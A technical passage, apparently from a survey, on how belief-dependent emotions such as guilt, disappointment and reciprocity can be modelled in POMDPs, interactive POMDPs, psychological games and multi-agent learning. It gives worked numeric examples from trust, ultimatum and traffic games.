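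In a belief MDP, the reward for an action is its average over the hidden states, Σₛ b(s) r(s, a). If the reward for grabbing is 4 − 5α and α is hidden from Bob, his average reward is therefore 4 − 5β. Battigalli and Dufwenberg pointed out this equivalence between α and β. A designer can write the reward with α, and the POMDP will account for Bob's uncertainty.

The equivalence can fail over repeated play if Bob sees his reward. If he grabs and receives 4 − 5α = 0, he learns that Ann's α was 0.8, whereas he would learn nothing new from a reward of 4 − 5β. The designer has to hide the reward from Bob or count it as one of his observations.

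### When the average is not enough

The equivalence also relies on 4 − 5α being linear. Suppose guilt grows with the square of Ann's expectation, so that grabbing is worth 4 − 5α². Bob thinks she is equally likely to be certain that he will share (α = 1) or certain that he will grab (α = 0). If his utility depends on her actual belief, grabbing is worth −1 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5, so he shares. If his utility depends instead on his estimate of her belief, β = 0.5, grabbing is worth 4 − 5β² = 2.75, so he grabs.

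When Bob cares about Ann's actual belief, the problem is still an ordinary POMDP, but he needs his whole distribution over α, not just its mean. If the squared term contains β instead, his reward is a non-linear function of his own belief. A reward that depends only on the hidden state and action can't reproduce this, because its average is always linear in his probabilities.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's taxi example has this second form. In their 2009 version, the passenger's utility is her wealth, minus her tip m, minus 2 × max{0, μ − m}, where μ is her own estimate of what the driver expects. Suppose she thinks he expects 10 dollars with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Then μ is 6, and she tips 6 dollars. If her guilt depended instead on his actual disappointment, each dollar of tip up to 10 would reduce her expected guilt by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, more than the 1 she loses by paying it,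 so she would tip 10.

*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) presents methods for rewards that depend on the agent's own belief, intended for information-gathering tasks. An agent looking for a hidden object can succeed without ever seeing it, by ruling out every other location, but a reward based only on the current state and action can't reflect this success. The paper's methods let the designer reward certainty directly, and they adapt existing POMDP solvers to such rewards, provided the reward is convex in the agent's belief. A function is convex if, between any two of its points, its graph never rises above the straight line joining them.

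The solvers need convexity because of how they store the value of each belief. For Bob's last move, the value of acting well is the larger of 2 and 4 − 5β, which is the higher of two straight lines at each β. For longer problems with more hidden states, the solver stores a set of planes and takes the highest one at each belief. This always gives a convex function. Araya-López and colleagues proved that a convex reward leads to a convex value function, so the same representation works. Planes that touch a curved convex reward from below can approximate it with a bounded error. If the reward is concave, the touching planes lie above it, and taking the highest one makes the approximation worse.

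Convexity also means that free information never makes the agent worse off on average. Suppose β is 0.4 because Bob thinks α is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. Without more information, he gets 2 on average whatever he does. If he could find out α first, he would grab in one case and get 4, and share in the other and get 2, for an average of 3.

Guilt in the trust game meets the condition, since 4 − 5β is linear and linear functions are convex. A passenger who cares about the driver's actual disappointment also meets it, because her expected guilt is linear in her probabilities. The 2009 formula does not meet it, because for a fixed tip the guilt term is zero until μ reaches the tip and then slopes downwards, which makes it concave.

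This does no harm if the passenger can tip any amount, because she tips μ, her loss is μ, and the value function is a straight line. But suppose she has only five-dollar notes and her estimate is 5. She tips 5 and loses nothing else. Now suppose the driver expects either 2.50 or 7.50, with equal probability, and she can find out which. If he expects 2.50, she loses 5 whether she tips 5 or tips nothing and feels guilty. If he expects 7.50, she loses 10 whether she tips 5 or 10. Her average loss is 7.50, so she would rather not ask. This seems psychologically plausible, but a solver that assumes convexity can't represent it. A possible alternative is tree search, which simulates possible futures and doesn't need to store planes. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts it to belief-dependent rewards and proves that one version converges.

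### When Ann reasons about Bob

In the smile example, Bob knew which values α could take and how each would affect Ann's face. But Ann may predict his behaviour by reasoning about what he wants and believes, including what he believes about her. To predict her α, Bob then has to model her reasoning about him.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) designed the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for this case in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Its hidden state, called the interactive state, consists of the physical state and a model of the other agent. The model can be as simple as a running average of past actions, or it can be an intentional model, in which the other agent has specified beliefs, preferences and abilities and acts rationally on them. Agents can't observe each other's models, and can change each other's beliefs only by doing something the other observes.

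The framework can represent Bob's guilt because it lets an agent's reward depend on its model of the other agent, although Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expected that usually only the physical state would matter. If Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob shares 90% of the time and a 30% chance that he shares 20% of the time, her α is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Bob's reward for grabbing at that interactive state is 4 − 5 × 0.69 = 0.55. Since this reward is a function of the hidden state, Bob's expected reward is linear in the probabilities he assigns to the hidden states, and the value function is still convex.

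After each step, Bob updates his belief as follows:

1. For each interactive state he considered possible, he works out what Ann would have done.
2. He works out how her action and his own would have changed the physical state.
3. He gives more weight to the possibilities that best predict what he has just observed.
4. For each thing Ann might have observed, he works out how she would have updated her own beliefs.
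5. He adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching each new interactive state, and rescales them to sum to 1.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the method with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. A player who listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose Bob and Ann both start with even odds, and Bob knows this about Ann. Both listen, and Bob hears a growl on the left, so he puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.85. Ann heard a separate growl, so her probability is now either 0.85 or 0.15. Bob thinks there is a 0.745 chance (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) that hers is 0.85. If they both listen again, he has to track three possible beliefs for her, and more if he is also unsure what she thinks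 about him.

If Ann's model of Bob includes his model of her, the beliefs can nest without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting by defining agents in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as random noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent about models up to level 1, and so on. A level-0 Ann can't learn what kind of person Bob is, because her model of the environment treats the odds of his sharing as fixed. For α to respond to evidence about him, Ann has to be at least at level 1 and Bob at level 2. Wherever the levels stop, Ann's α concerns a simpler Bob than the one she is playing with, and the size of the error depends on the game.

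Adding more levels of nested beliefs would not remove the difficulty completely. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that a perfectly rational agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself. This leads to an impossibility result based on self-reference, which they compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### The cost of nested beliefs

If an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP at level l takes about as much work as solving M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is around 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. POMDPs with a fixed number of steps are already PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, they are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve all of them exactly. Both results also hold for I-POMDPs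 with finitely many levels.

Practical solvers therefore approximate. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes several for ordinary POMDPs. Some calculate values only for a sample of the beliefs the agent could reach. A faster method, QMDP, assumes the agent will see the full state after its next action, so it never chooses an action just to gather information. All the solvers it describes need a model of the environment, or at least a simulator. For Bob, either one would have to include how Ann's expectations change, which is the part the designer is least likely to have.

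Most early I-POMDP solvers similarly assume that the agent knows everything about the others except their beliefs, according to *Learning Theory of Mind for Multi-agent Planning* (Zhao, 2020). One such method represents nested beliefs with a random sample of possibilities, and another replaces the other agent's POMDP with a simpler, fully observable problem. Zhao instead had the agent learn how another agent's beliefs change. In the test game, a police officer tries to catch a thief who doesn't know which of the other agents is the officer. When the thief was fast, the learning agent, playing the officer, hid its identity and caught him almost every time, while agents trained with other methods chased him and so revealed that they were the officer. When the thief was slow, all the methods did about equally well.

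Zhao's agent learned that it was worse off when the thief recognised it. This shows that a program can estimate another agent's belief well enough to attach a value to it. But the belief mattered because it affected whether the thief got away. A guilty Bob cares about α even after the game ends, when α can no longer affect what Ann does.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by simplifying how agents reason. Level-0 agents act at random or follow a simple rule, and each higher level responds as well as it can to the levels below. An agent starts with an estimate of the average level in the population and revises it as it plays. For example, if its initial estimate is 1, with the weight of two observations, and it then sees opponents play at levels 2, 2 and 1, its new estimate is (2 + 5)/(2 + 3)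 = 1.4. In the version that needs less computation, the agent only once solves a set of ordinary decision problems, whose number is proportional to its own level. Zhu and colleagues left experiments to later work. Their rewards depend only on the state and the joint action, so a designer would have to add guilt separately.

Other systems replace the explicit calculation with a neural network. *NestRL* (2026) trains agents in stages, and the agents in each stage play against a fixed set of policies from the previous one. The network compresses the history of play into a list of numbers that stands in for the agent's nested beliefs, and the policy uses these numbers and the current observation to choose actions. The list may be enough for choosing good actions, but none of its numbers has to correspond to α. To give Bob a reward of 4 − 5α, the designer would still have to extract α from the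 list or train a separate model to predict it.

*AutoToM* (2025) has language models infer what people believe, and uses the I-POMDP's levels to represent beliefs about beliefs. In one comparison, it scored 88.67% on questions about beliefs, while the best language model tested alone scored 62.67%. These questions test whether a system can infer a belief from a description. Bob has to infer Ann's belief and also predict how it will change in response to his actions.

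Miura and Zilberstein proposed their observer-aware model because of these difficulties. They argue that the general problem of planning around an observer's beliefs is an I-POMDP. Their model simplifies the problem by fixing in advance how the observer reasons, but an observer who reasons about the agent more deeply than the designer assumed will reach different conclusions from those the model predicts.

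### Public beliefs

Players can sometimes avoid nested beliefs by tracking what everyone knows in common. A public belief state is the probabilities that an outsider would assign to the hidden facts after seeing only what all the players have seen. Every player can calculate it and knows that the others can too. The idea appears in work on decentralised control by Nayyar and colleagues, and in the game-playing programs Bayesian Action Decoder and ReBeL.

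The simplest case is a game in which nobody has private information. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which neither player sees the state, but both start with the same belief and see the same actions and signals. Such a game is equivalent to a fully observable game whose states are the players' shared beliefs. This new game has infinitely many states and can still be very hard to solve. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for long games, an algorithm can approximate the game's value if the players' beliefs tend to return close to some fixed belief, but that no algorithm can compute the value exactly in all such games.

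In these games, the players can update the shared belief without knowing each other's policies, because they see every action and no player has private information that an action could reveal. When a player does have private information, the update depends on that player's policy. Suppose Bob is equally likely to be scrupulous or unscrupulous, and only he knows which. Scrupulous Bob always shares, while unscrupulous Bob shares one time in four. If Ann knows these policies, her α is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. When she sees him share, the probability that he is scrupulous rises to 0.8, and her α for the next round rises to 0.85. But if unscrupulous Bob also always shares, the probability that he is scrupulous stays at 0.5 after she sees him share.

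The public belief therefore depends on the policies as well as the actions, and every player has to know the policies to calculate it. This is easy when a program plays against copies of itself, but much harder with humans or independently trained agents. Policies also keep changing during training.

Even if Ann knows the policy, the public belief alone doesn't determine Bob's guilt. It contains the probability that he is scrupulous, but α also depends on how often each kind of Bob shares. One solution is to imagine a coordinator who sees the public belief and, at each step, chooses how likely each kind of Bob is to take each action. If we treat these probabilities together as the coordinator's action, α and Bob's expected utility are both functions of the state and the action. For example, when Bob has no private information, the coordinator chooses p, the probability that Bob shares, and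 receives 4 − 7p + 5p².

This makes the reward Markov again, but only if Bob is committed to the rule. Suppose Bob's sensitivity to guilt θ is only 0.8, and Ann can opt out, so that she trusts him only if α is at least 0.5. The coordinator's best choice is p = 0.5, which is just enough for Ann to trust Bob and is worth 2.6 to him on average. But once she has trusted him, grabbing is worth 3.2 to him and sharing is worth 2. If nothing holds him to the rule, he will always grab, and if Ann realises this, she will opt out.

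### Beliefs about types and beliefs about actions

Game theorists have run into the same obstacle. In a Bayesian game, the standard model of incomplete information, each player has a type, which contains the player's private information and beliefs about the other players' types. Since types contain beliefs, they might seem able to represent Ann's expectations too.

*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) shows that adding the co-player's beliefs to the state works for some motives. In one of its examples, a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question to which he doesn't know the answer. A right answer is worth 5 to him and passing is worth −2. A wrong answer is worth −5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if she does, because he is more embarrassed. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average if she doesn't know the answer and −5 if she does,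 so he guesses if he thinks she doesn't know it and passes if he thinks she does. The model can represent this dependence on her beliefs because they are about the answer to the question, which is part of the state.

This approach can't represent a player who wants to surprise someone by acting unexpectedly. The state contains no actions, so the types contain beliefs about types but not about actions. Guilt in the trust game has the same problem because Ann's α is a belief about an action.

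The obvious remedy is to let each type determine an action, so that beliefs about types are also beliefs about actions, but this conflicts with the definition of equilibrium. To check whether a player is doing the best she can, a game theorist has to compare her action with others that a player of the same type could take, and there are none if the type fixes the action.

Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by giving each player an intended action and an actual action. The intended action depends on the player's type, and other players can have beliefs about it. The player chooses the actual action freely, but in equilibrium it must match the intended one. The paper shows that this framework includes the static version of the original psychological games, but some games in it have no equilibrium. Suppose a player's opponent knows what she intends, and she gets a reward of 1 for taking an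 action he thought impossible and 0 otherwise. Whatever single action she intends, he expects it, so she does better by taking another one, and the two actions never match.

The same split appears when a designer adds Ann's belief to the state. Her expectation comes from a running average or a model of Bob, which serves as the intended action, and Bob can still act differently. His reward can be Markov as long as her expectation is allowed to differ from his policy. If the two must match, his reward depends on his policy again.

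## Which parts of dynamic programming still work?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms never compare whole policies. They estimate how good each state is and then choose actions one state at a time. This approach comes from dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by working backwards from the end. It relies on the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

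V(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s onwards, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the average value of the next state, weighted by T and discounted by γ. Value-based algorithms such as Q-learning estimate these values from experience. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the next state. This works because V(s′) depends only on what can happen from s′ onwards, not on how the agent got there or what it would have done in other states.

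A related result is the one-shot deviation principle. If an agent can't improve a plan by changing its action at any single step, it can't improve the plan by changing several steps either. A plan that covers ten states with two actions in each has 1,023 alternatives, but an algorithm only has to check the ten that differ from it in a single state.

### Planning with fixed beliefs

The principle can still hold when utilities depend on beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg state a version for psychological games in which a player's utility may depend on everyone's beliefs and the other players' plans, but not on her own plan.

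Their calculation starts by fixing all of a player's beliefs, including her beliefs about what others believe. Each ending of the game then has an expected utility. The value of an action is the average value of the positions it could lead to, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to the other players' moves. The value of a position is the value of the best action there. This is the Bellman equation with histories in place of states and all the reward given at the end. Her beliefs may change as she sees more of the game, as Bob's β does when Ann trusts him, but they don't depend on the plan she is considering.

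This recursion finds the best reply to given beliefs. In an equilibrium the beliefs must also be correct, which requires a separate search. In the trust game with guilt, one can guess how likely Ann thinks Bob is to share, put that number into his utility, solve the resulting ordinary game backwards, and check whether the solution agrees with the guess:

| Guess for α | Value of grabbing | Bob's best choice | Ann's best choice | Is the guess correct? |
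|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Grab | Opt out | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2 | Either | Opt out | Yes, if Bob shares 40% of the time |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Share | Trust | No, he always shares |
| 1 | −1 | Share | Trust | Yes |

Dynamic programming solves each row without difficulty, but it can't say which rows to try, and three of these four are equilibria.

In an ordinary finite game where players take turns and see every move, backward induction always finds an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. When rewards depend on beliefs, there may be no such equilibrium, as in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's trust game with reciprocity. Bob's utility is his money plus 4/3 times his kindness to Ann times her kindness to him. His kindness is 1 if he shares and −1 if he grabs. He puts hers at 1.5 − β, where β is his estimate of the probability she gives to his sharing. If β is below 0.75, he prefers to share, but then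 Ann should expect him to share and β should be 1. If β is above 0.75, he prefers to grab, and β should be 0. In the only equilibrium, Ann trusts Bob and thinks he will share with probability 0.75. Battigalli and Dufwenberg interpret that number as Ann's uncertainty about Bob, so he doesn't have to randomise.

Their equilibrium concept also assumes that players never revise their beliefs about what the others believe, so they treat an unexpected move as a mistake. Battigalli and Dufwenberg find this questionable, and give a game where it changes the outcome. Player 1 chooses top, middle or bottom, and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 gets 2 from middle whatever player 2 does. She gets 3 from top if he goes left and 3 from bottom if he goes right, and nothing from either otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 from right. His payoff from left depends on his estimate of the probability she assigned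 to left. It equals 4 times the difference between his estimate if he sees her choose top and his estimate if he sees her choose bottom.

If he never revises his beliefs about her beliefs, the difference is zero, so he chooses right and she chooses bottom. But a rational player 1 chooses top only if she thinks he is at least 2/3 likely to choose left, and bottom only if she thinks he is at most 1/3 likely to. If he reasons this way after she chooses top, left is worth at least 4/3 to him, so he chooses left. If she foresees this, she chooses top. The equilibrium calculation excludes this outcome because it doesn't let him infer her beliefs from her choice.

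### Utilities that depend on one's own plan

Battigalli and colleagues define own-plan independence to mean that a player's utility for each way the game could end stays the same if her plan changes but her beliefs about everyone else do not. They show that when this holds, dynamic programming finds her rational plans and she never needs to randomise.

Battigalli and colleagues classify guilt aversion, regret avoidance and concern for one's reputation as independent of a player's own plan. Bob's guilt depends on what Ann expected, and his regret depends on the best he could have done. Anxiety and suspense don't meet this definition, and neither do utilities that compare what a player gets with what she expected to get. Battigalli and colleagues treat anger and reciprocity as urges that change a player's preferences at a particular moment, so these don't meet it either.

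Disappointment shows what goes wrong. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Ann can opt out and get nothing, or trust Bob, which creates a surplus of 4 dollars. Bob can then grab 3 dollars and leave her 1, or let her decide the division. If he lets her decide, she can split the money equally or reward him with the 3 dollars he could have grabbed. Let α now be the probability she assigns to Bob letting her decide.

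If Ann plans to split, she expects 1 dollar with probability 1 − α and 2 dollars with probability α, for an average of 1 + α. If Bob grabs, she gets 1 dollar, which is α less than she expected. With a sensitivity to disappointment of θ, that ending is worth 1 − θα to her, so the whole plan is worth

(1 − α)(1 − θα) + 2α

If she plans to reward him, she expects 1 dollar whatever he does, so she can't be disappointed. With α = 0.5 and θ = 8, the values are:

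| Ann's plan | If Bob grabs | If Bob leaves the choice to her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out | – | – | 0 |
| Trust, then split | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Trust, then reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best plan is to trust Bob and reward him. But once he has left the choice to her, he can no longer grab, and splitting gives her 2 dollars instead of 1. She would abandon the plan at that point, and she can see this from the start.

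The one-shot deviation principle fails here. Suppose Ann plans to opt out, and to split if she ever gets the chance. If she changes only the first step, her plan becomes "trust, then split", which is worth −0.5 instead of 0. If she changes only the last step, she rewards Bob when she could split, which costs her a dollar at that point. Neither change helps on its own, but making both would raise her utility from 0 to 1.

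The Bellman equation fails for the same reason. If Bob grabs, the game ends and Ann has 1 dollar. That position is worth 1 to her if she had planned to reward him and −3 if she had planned to split, even though her plan was for a different branch of the game. A program that stores one value for "Bob grabbed" can't represent both.

The example also depends on disappointment never falling below zero. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's printed formula lets it go negative, but the values they calculate require the limit. Without it, getting 2 dollars when she expected 1.50 would please Ann as much as getting 1 dollar upsets her. The two effects would cancel on average, so the plan to split would be worth 1.5 and she would have no reason to avoid it.

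Weak disappointment does less harm. With α at 0.5, the plan to trust and split is worth 1.5 − 0.25θ. If θ is below 2, this is the best plan and Ann will carry it out. If θ is between 2 and 6, she would rather plan to reward Bob, but trusting and splitting is still better than opting out. Above 6, she is better off not trusting him at all.

### Consistent planning

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's solution is consistent planning, an idea they take from a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. Ann considers only plans that she will carry out, and picks the best one. She knows that she would split at the end, so she compares trusting and then splitting, which is worth −0.5, with opting out, which is worth 0, and opts out. If she could commit to rewarding Bob, for example by signing a contract, she would get 1.

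The calculation still runs backwards from the last move, but it no longer finds the plan with the highest expected utility. It assumes that Ann, earlier in the game, has to predict her own final choice almost as if it were another player's.

The answer also depends on whether Ann's expectations change as soon as she considers a different plan. They do in the calculation above. In the later definition of rational planning by Battigalli and colleagues, a player compares actions while her original expectation stays fixed, which reverses the result in this game. If Ann plans to opt out, she expects no money and can't be disappointed, so she would rather trust Bob, which would be worth 1.5. If she plans to trust and split, she expects 1.50 dollars. Opting out would then leave her 1.50 short and be worth −12, so she goes through with her plan, even though it is worth −0.5. A designer who wants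 an agent to feel disappointment therefore has to specify both when its expectations change and how much it minds falling short of them.

Even with this settled, the agent may have no deterministic plan that it would carry out. Battigalli and colleagues describe an ultimatum game in which Ann can make Bob a fair offer, which gives him 2 dollars, or a greedy one, which gives him 1 and her 3. If he rejects the greedy offer, both get nothing. Bob becomes frustrated if he can no longer get as much as he expected, and frustration makes him want to reduce Ann's payoff. If he thinks a fair offer has probability 0.5 and plans to accept a greedy one with probability p, he expects 1 + 0.5p dollars. After a greedy offer the most he can get is 1, so his frustration is 0.5p. With his sensitivity to anger set to 1, accepting is worth 1 − 3 × 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p, and rejecting is worth 0.

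If Bob plans to accept (p = 1), accepting is worth −0.5, so he rejects. If he plans to reject (p = 0), he expects less and is not frustrated, so accepting is worth 1 and he accepts. He is willing to follow his own plan only if p = 2/3. A learning agent that always switched to the better action, and updated its expectations to match, would keep alternating between accepting and rejecting.

### Why backward induction can't always find an equilibrium

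Backward induction can also fail when players' rewards don't depend on their own plans. If beliefs are fixed, the recursion finds each player's best reply. But finding an equilibrium this way means working out the beliefs during the recursion, and those beliefs may concern moves it hasn't reached yet.

Suppose Bob feels no guilt in the trust game, but is more grateful the less he expected Ann to trust him. Let τ be the probability he assigned beforehand to her trusting him. Sharing is worth 2 to him, as before, and grabbing is worth 4τ. So he grabs if τ is above 1/2 and shares if it is below.

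Backward induction starts with Bob's move, but his best action depends on τ. In equilibrium, τ must equal the probability that Ann trusts him, which depends on what he will do. If τ is 1, Bob grabs, so Ann opts out and τ would have to be 0. If τ is 0, Bob shares, so Ann trusts him and τ would have to be 1. In the only equilibrium, Ann trusts Bob half the time and he shares half the time. Finding it requires solving for both moves together.

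The calculation is easy in a game with two moves. In a longer game, any later reward might depend on beliefs about any earlier move, so the calculation no longer splits into separate steps.

### Solving one psychological game per state

*Expectation vs. Reality* restores backward induction by restricting which beliefs can affect rewards. The reward in a state may depend on beliefs about the actions players take in that state, but not on beliefs about earlier or later moves. The paper applies this approach to concurrent stochastic games (Markov games) with a fixed number of steps.

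The algorithm, which extends PRISM-games, works as follows:

1. It sets the value of every state after the last step to zero for every player.
2. Moving back one step, it builds a one-shot psychological game for each state. The payoff for each combination of actions is the immediate reward, which may contain unknown action probabilities, plus the average value of the next state.
3. It finds an equilibrium of that game and records what the equilibrium is worth to each player.
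4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the first step.

Most of the work is in step 3. The program goes through every possible support, which specifies the actions each player uses with positive probability. For each support, it solves a non-linear optimisation problem in which the actions a player uses must be equally good for her, and the ones she doesn't use must be no better. Beliefs must match the actual probabilities, so the formulas use the same unknowns for both. The program then picks the solution with the highest total utility for all players.

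A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and the number of combinations is the product of these counts across players. Two players with two actions each have 9 combinations. With ten actions each, they have 1,046,529, and the program must go through them at every state. Ordinary games also have exponentially many supports, but, as the suspense example showed, a psychological game can require a search over randomised choices even when only one player can act.

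The trust game with guilt fits the restriction, because 4 − 5α depends on a belief about the action Bob takes in his own state. Solving that state gives the three equilibria found earlier, in which he shares with probability 0, 0.4 or 1. Always sharing and always grabbing tie, with a total utility of 4 each. The program breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered player, so if Ann is player 1, it picks sharing and she trusts him.

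This result is fragile, because picking the best equilibrium at each state doesn't guarantee the best one for the whole game. If grabbing were worth 4.1 − 5α, always grabbing would have a total of 4.1 and the program would pick it. At Ann's earlier state, trusting would then be worth nothing to her, so she would opt out and the players would get 2 in total. The equilibrium in which she trusts and he shares would still exist and give them 4.

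### Traffic examples

*Expectation vs. Reality* tests the method on models of road users. In the simplest one, a car that has right of way can slow down or maintain its speed, while a pedestrian can wait or cross illegally. Each player's payoffs depend on what they expect the other to do. For example, if the car maintains its speed and the pedestrian waits, the car's payoff is 1 plus the probability it assigned to the pedestrian waiting. Crossing also lowers the pedestrian's payoff by μ times the probability of crossing, a penalty that represents the fear of being caught.

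For every value of μ, there is an equilibrium in which the car maintains its speed and the pedestrian waits. Low values also allow other equilibria. In one of these, at μ = 2, the car slows down with probability 3/4 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2, so the pedestrian walks out in front of a car that has not slowed one time in eight. At μ = 5, only the safe equilibrium remains, and the payoffs imply that the unsafe ones disappear once μ exceeds 4.

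The pedestrian's penalty contains the pedestrian's own probability of crossing, so it is a form of own-plan dependence. It doesn't cause the inconsistency seen in Ann's disappointment game, because it depends only on the plan for the current state. Ann's payoff after Bob grabbed depended on her plan for a different state, and the restriction rules out that kind of dependence.

In the second model, a cyclist meets a vehicle that is either autonomous or driven by a human. The cyclist can yield, walk across or cycle across, and the vehicle can go or stop. The model adapts an earlier game without psychological payoffs, in which collisions fall as the share of autonomous vehicles rises. If more than 14/17 of vehicles (about 82%) are autonomous, the earlier game has only one equilibrium, in which the cyclist cycles across and the vehicle stops.

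The psychological version multiplies the cyclist's payoffs by how likely the cyclist thinks each type of vehicle is, and it has an indifferent third player choose the type. The paper reports two additional equilibria. In both, exactly 14/17 of the vehicles are autonomous and the cyclist yields. The vehicle always goes in one equilibrium and stops about 97% of the time in the other.

This is weak evidence that the psychological payoffs matter. In the earlier game, at exactly 14/17, a vehicle is indifferent between going and stopping when the cyclist yields, and the payoffs at that value support the same two outcomes. The additional equilibria seem to arise because the share of autonomous vehicles is now determined within the model, whereas the earlier game fixed it in advance.

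The third model repeats the pedestrian crossing for up to ten rounds and is the only one of the three that needs backward induction. The restriction doesn't allow beliefs about earlier rounds, so the model stores past behaviour in the state. One counter rises when the car slows down and falls when it doesn't, and a second rises when the pedestrian waits and falls when they don't. An attention coefficient gives the probability that a counter registers what happened. The payoffs combine these counters with the players' expectations for the current round.

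With μ = 1, higher attention makes the pedestrian cross less often on average and raises the pedestrian's utility, especially over more rounds. The car also slows down less often, which the paper presents as desirable because the car has right of way. These results are averages over ten runs for each setting. In each run, the program chose at random among the equilibria at every state because calculating all combinations was impractical. The results therefore describe a typical equilibrium, and players who reliably settled on a particular one could behave differently.

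The computing times are modest. When attention is strictly between 0 and 1, five rounds produce 91 states and take about 6 seconds, while ten rounds produce 506 states and take about 59 seconds. But each state has only two players with two actions each, so these times don't show how long the program would take with more actions.

### What the restriction excludes

Allowing only beliefs about the current state excludes some of the games that psychological game theory was developed to explain. In the ultimatum game in *Expectation vs. Reality*, whether player 1 was kind depends on what she expected player 2 to do, and player 2's wish to reciprocate depends on the proposal player 1 has already made. Neither dependency fits into a single state, so the paper treats the proposal and the response as simultaneous.

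This changes the game so that player 2 chooses "accept" or "reject" without seeing the proposal. A fair proposal gives each player 5 units of money whatever player 2 chooses, but in the paper's payoffs, rejecting it is still as unkind as rejecting a greedy one. When both players' sensitivity to reciprocity is 1, a fair proposal with "accept" is an equilibrium worth 14 to each player. A greedy proposal with "reject" is also an equilibrium, worth 11.25 to each, because both players enjoy returning the other's hostility. The program reports the first because its total payoff is higher.

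Only the simplest form of guilt fits the restriction. The formula 4 − 5α assumes that Ann planned to trust Bob. If she planned to trust him only with probability t, she expected (1 − t) + 2αt dollars, because opting out would have given her 1 dollar. With α = 0.8, she expected 1.60 dollars if t was 1 and 1.30 dollars if t was 0.5, so Bob should feel less guilty about grabbing in the second case. But t describes Ann's move in an earlier state, and the algorithm hasn't calculated it yet when it reaches Bob's state.

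## What happens when co-players' beliefs follow the agent's own behaviour?

The methods in the last section search for beliefs that match the players' behaviour. When an agent starts learning, its co-players' beliefs usually don't match its behaviour. Ann learns what to expect from Bob while Bob is still learning what to do, so his reward for the same action keeps changing as her expectations change.

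### Rewards that change during training

Learning alongside other agents is already difficult because their policies change. If Ann starts trusting Bob less often, what he learned earlier about the value of the game is out of date. With guilt, Bob's reward for the same action also changes with Ann's beliefs. Even if the rules make Ann trust Bob every time, a grab earns him 3 when she expects him to share 20% of the time (α = 0.2), but nothing once she has come to expect sharing 80% of the time.

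This can cause errors in the many programs that store past steps with their rewards and train on random samples of them. If half of the recorded grabs earned 3 and half earned 0, Q-learning would estimate the value of grabbing at about 1.5. Sharing is worth 2, so Bob would share, even if α is now 0.2 and grabbing is worth 3. The program could avoid this by recalculating old rewards from Ann's current belief, but it would need access to that belief.

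Battigalli and Dufwenberg see this as the main issue for a theory of learning in psychological games. In ordinary games, economists often argue that players learn an equilibrium by seeing what the others do over repeated play. In a psychological game they would also have to learn what the others believe, and players can't usually observe beliefs, even afterwards.

### An agent that takes beliefs as given

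The calculations below extend Battigalli and Dufwenberg's trust game to learning, which their paper did not simulate. Bob's sensitivity to guilt is 2.5, as before, and Ann has to trust him every round. After each round, she moves α a tenth of the way towards 1 if he shared, or towards 0 if he grabbed. Bob knows α and picks the action with the higher payoff in the current round, so he shares if α is above 0.4 and grabs if it is below.

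| Rounds played | α if it starts at 0.3 | Value of grabbing | α if it starts at 0.5 | Value of grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.48 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.82 | 0.94 | −0.70 |

With the same reward function and learning rule, Bob's behaviour depends only on Ann's initial expectation, α. If α starts at 0.3, he grabs every time, and each grab reduces the guilt from the next one. If it starts at 0.5, he shares every time, and each act of sharing makes grabbing less attractive.

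The two end points, α = 0 and α = 1, are the beliefs in two of the game's three psychological equilibria. Learning is unlikely to settle at the third, α = 0.4, where Bob is indifferent. Whichever action he takes there moves α away from 0.4, and his later choices push it further in the same direction.

Reciprocity has the opposite effect. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's version, Bob prefers to share when β is below 0.75 and to grab when it is above. If Ann learns slowly and Bob knows α, α hovers around 0.75, the equilibrium value. If her belief instead jumped to match his latest choice each time, he would alternate between sharing and grabbing forever.

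### An agent that counts its effect on beliefs

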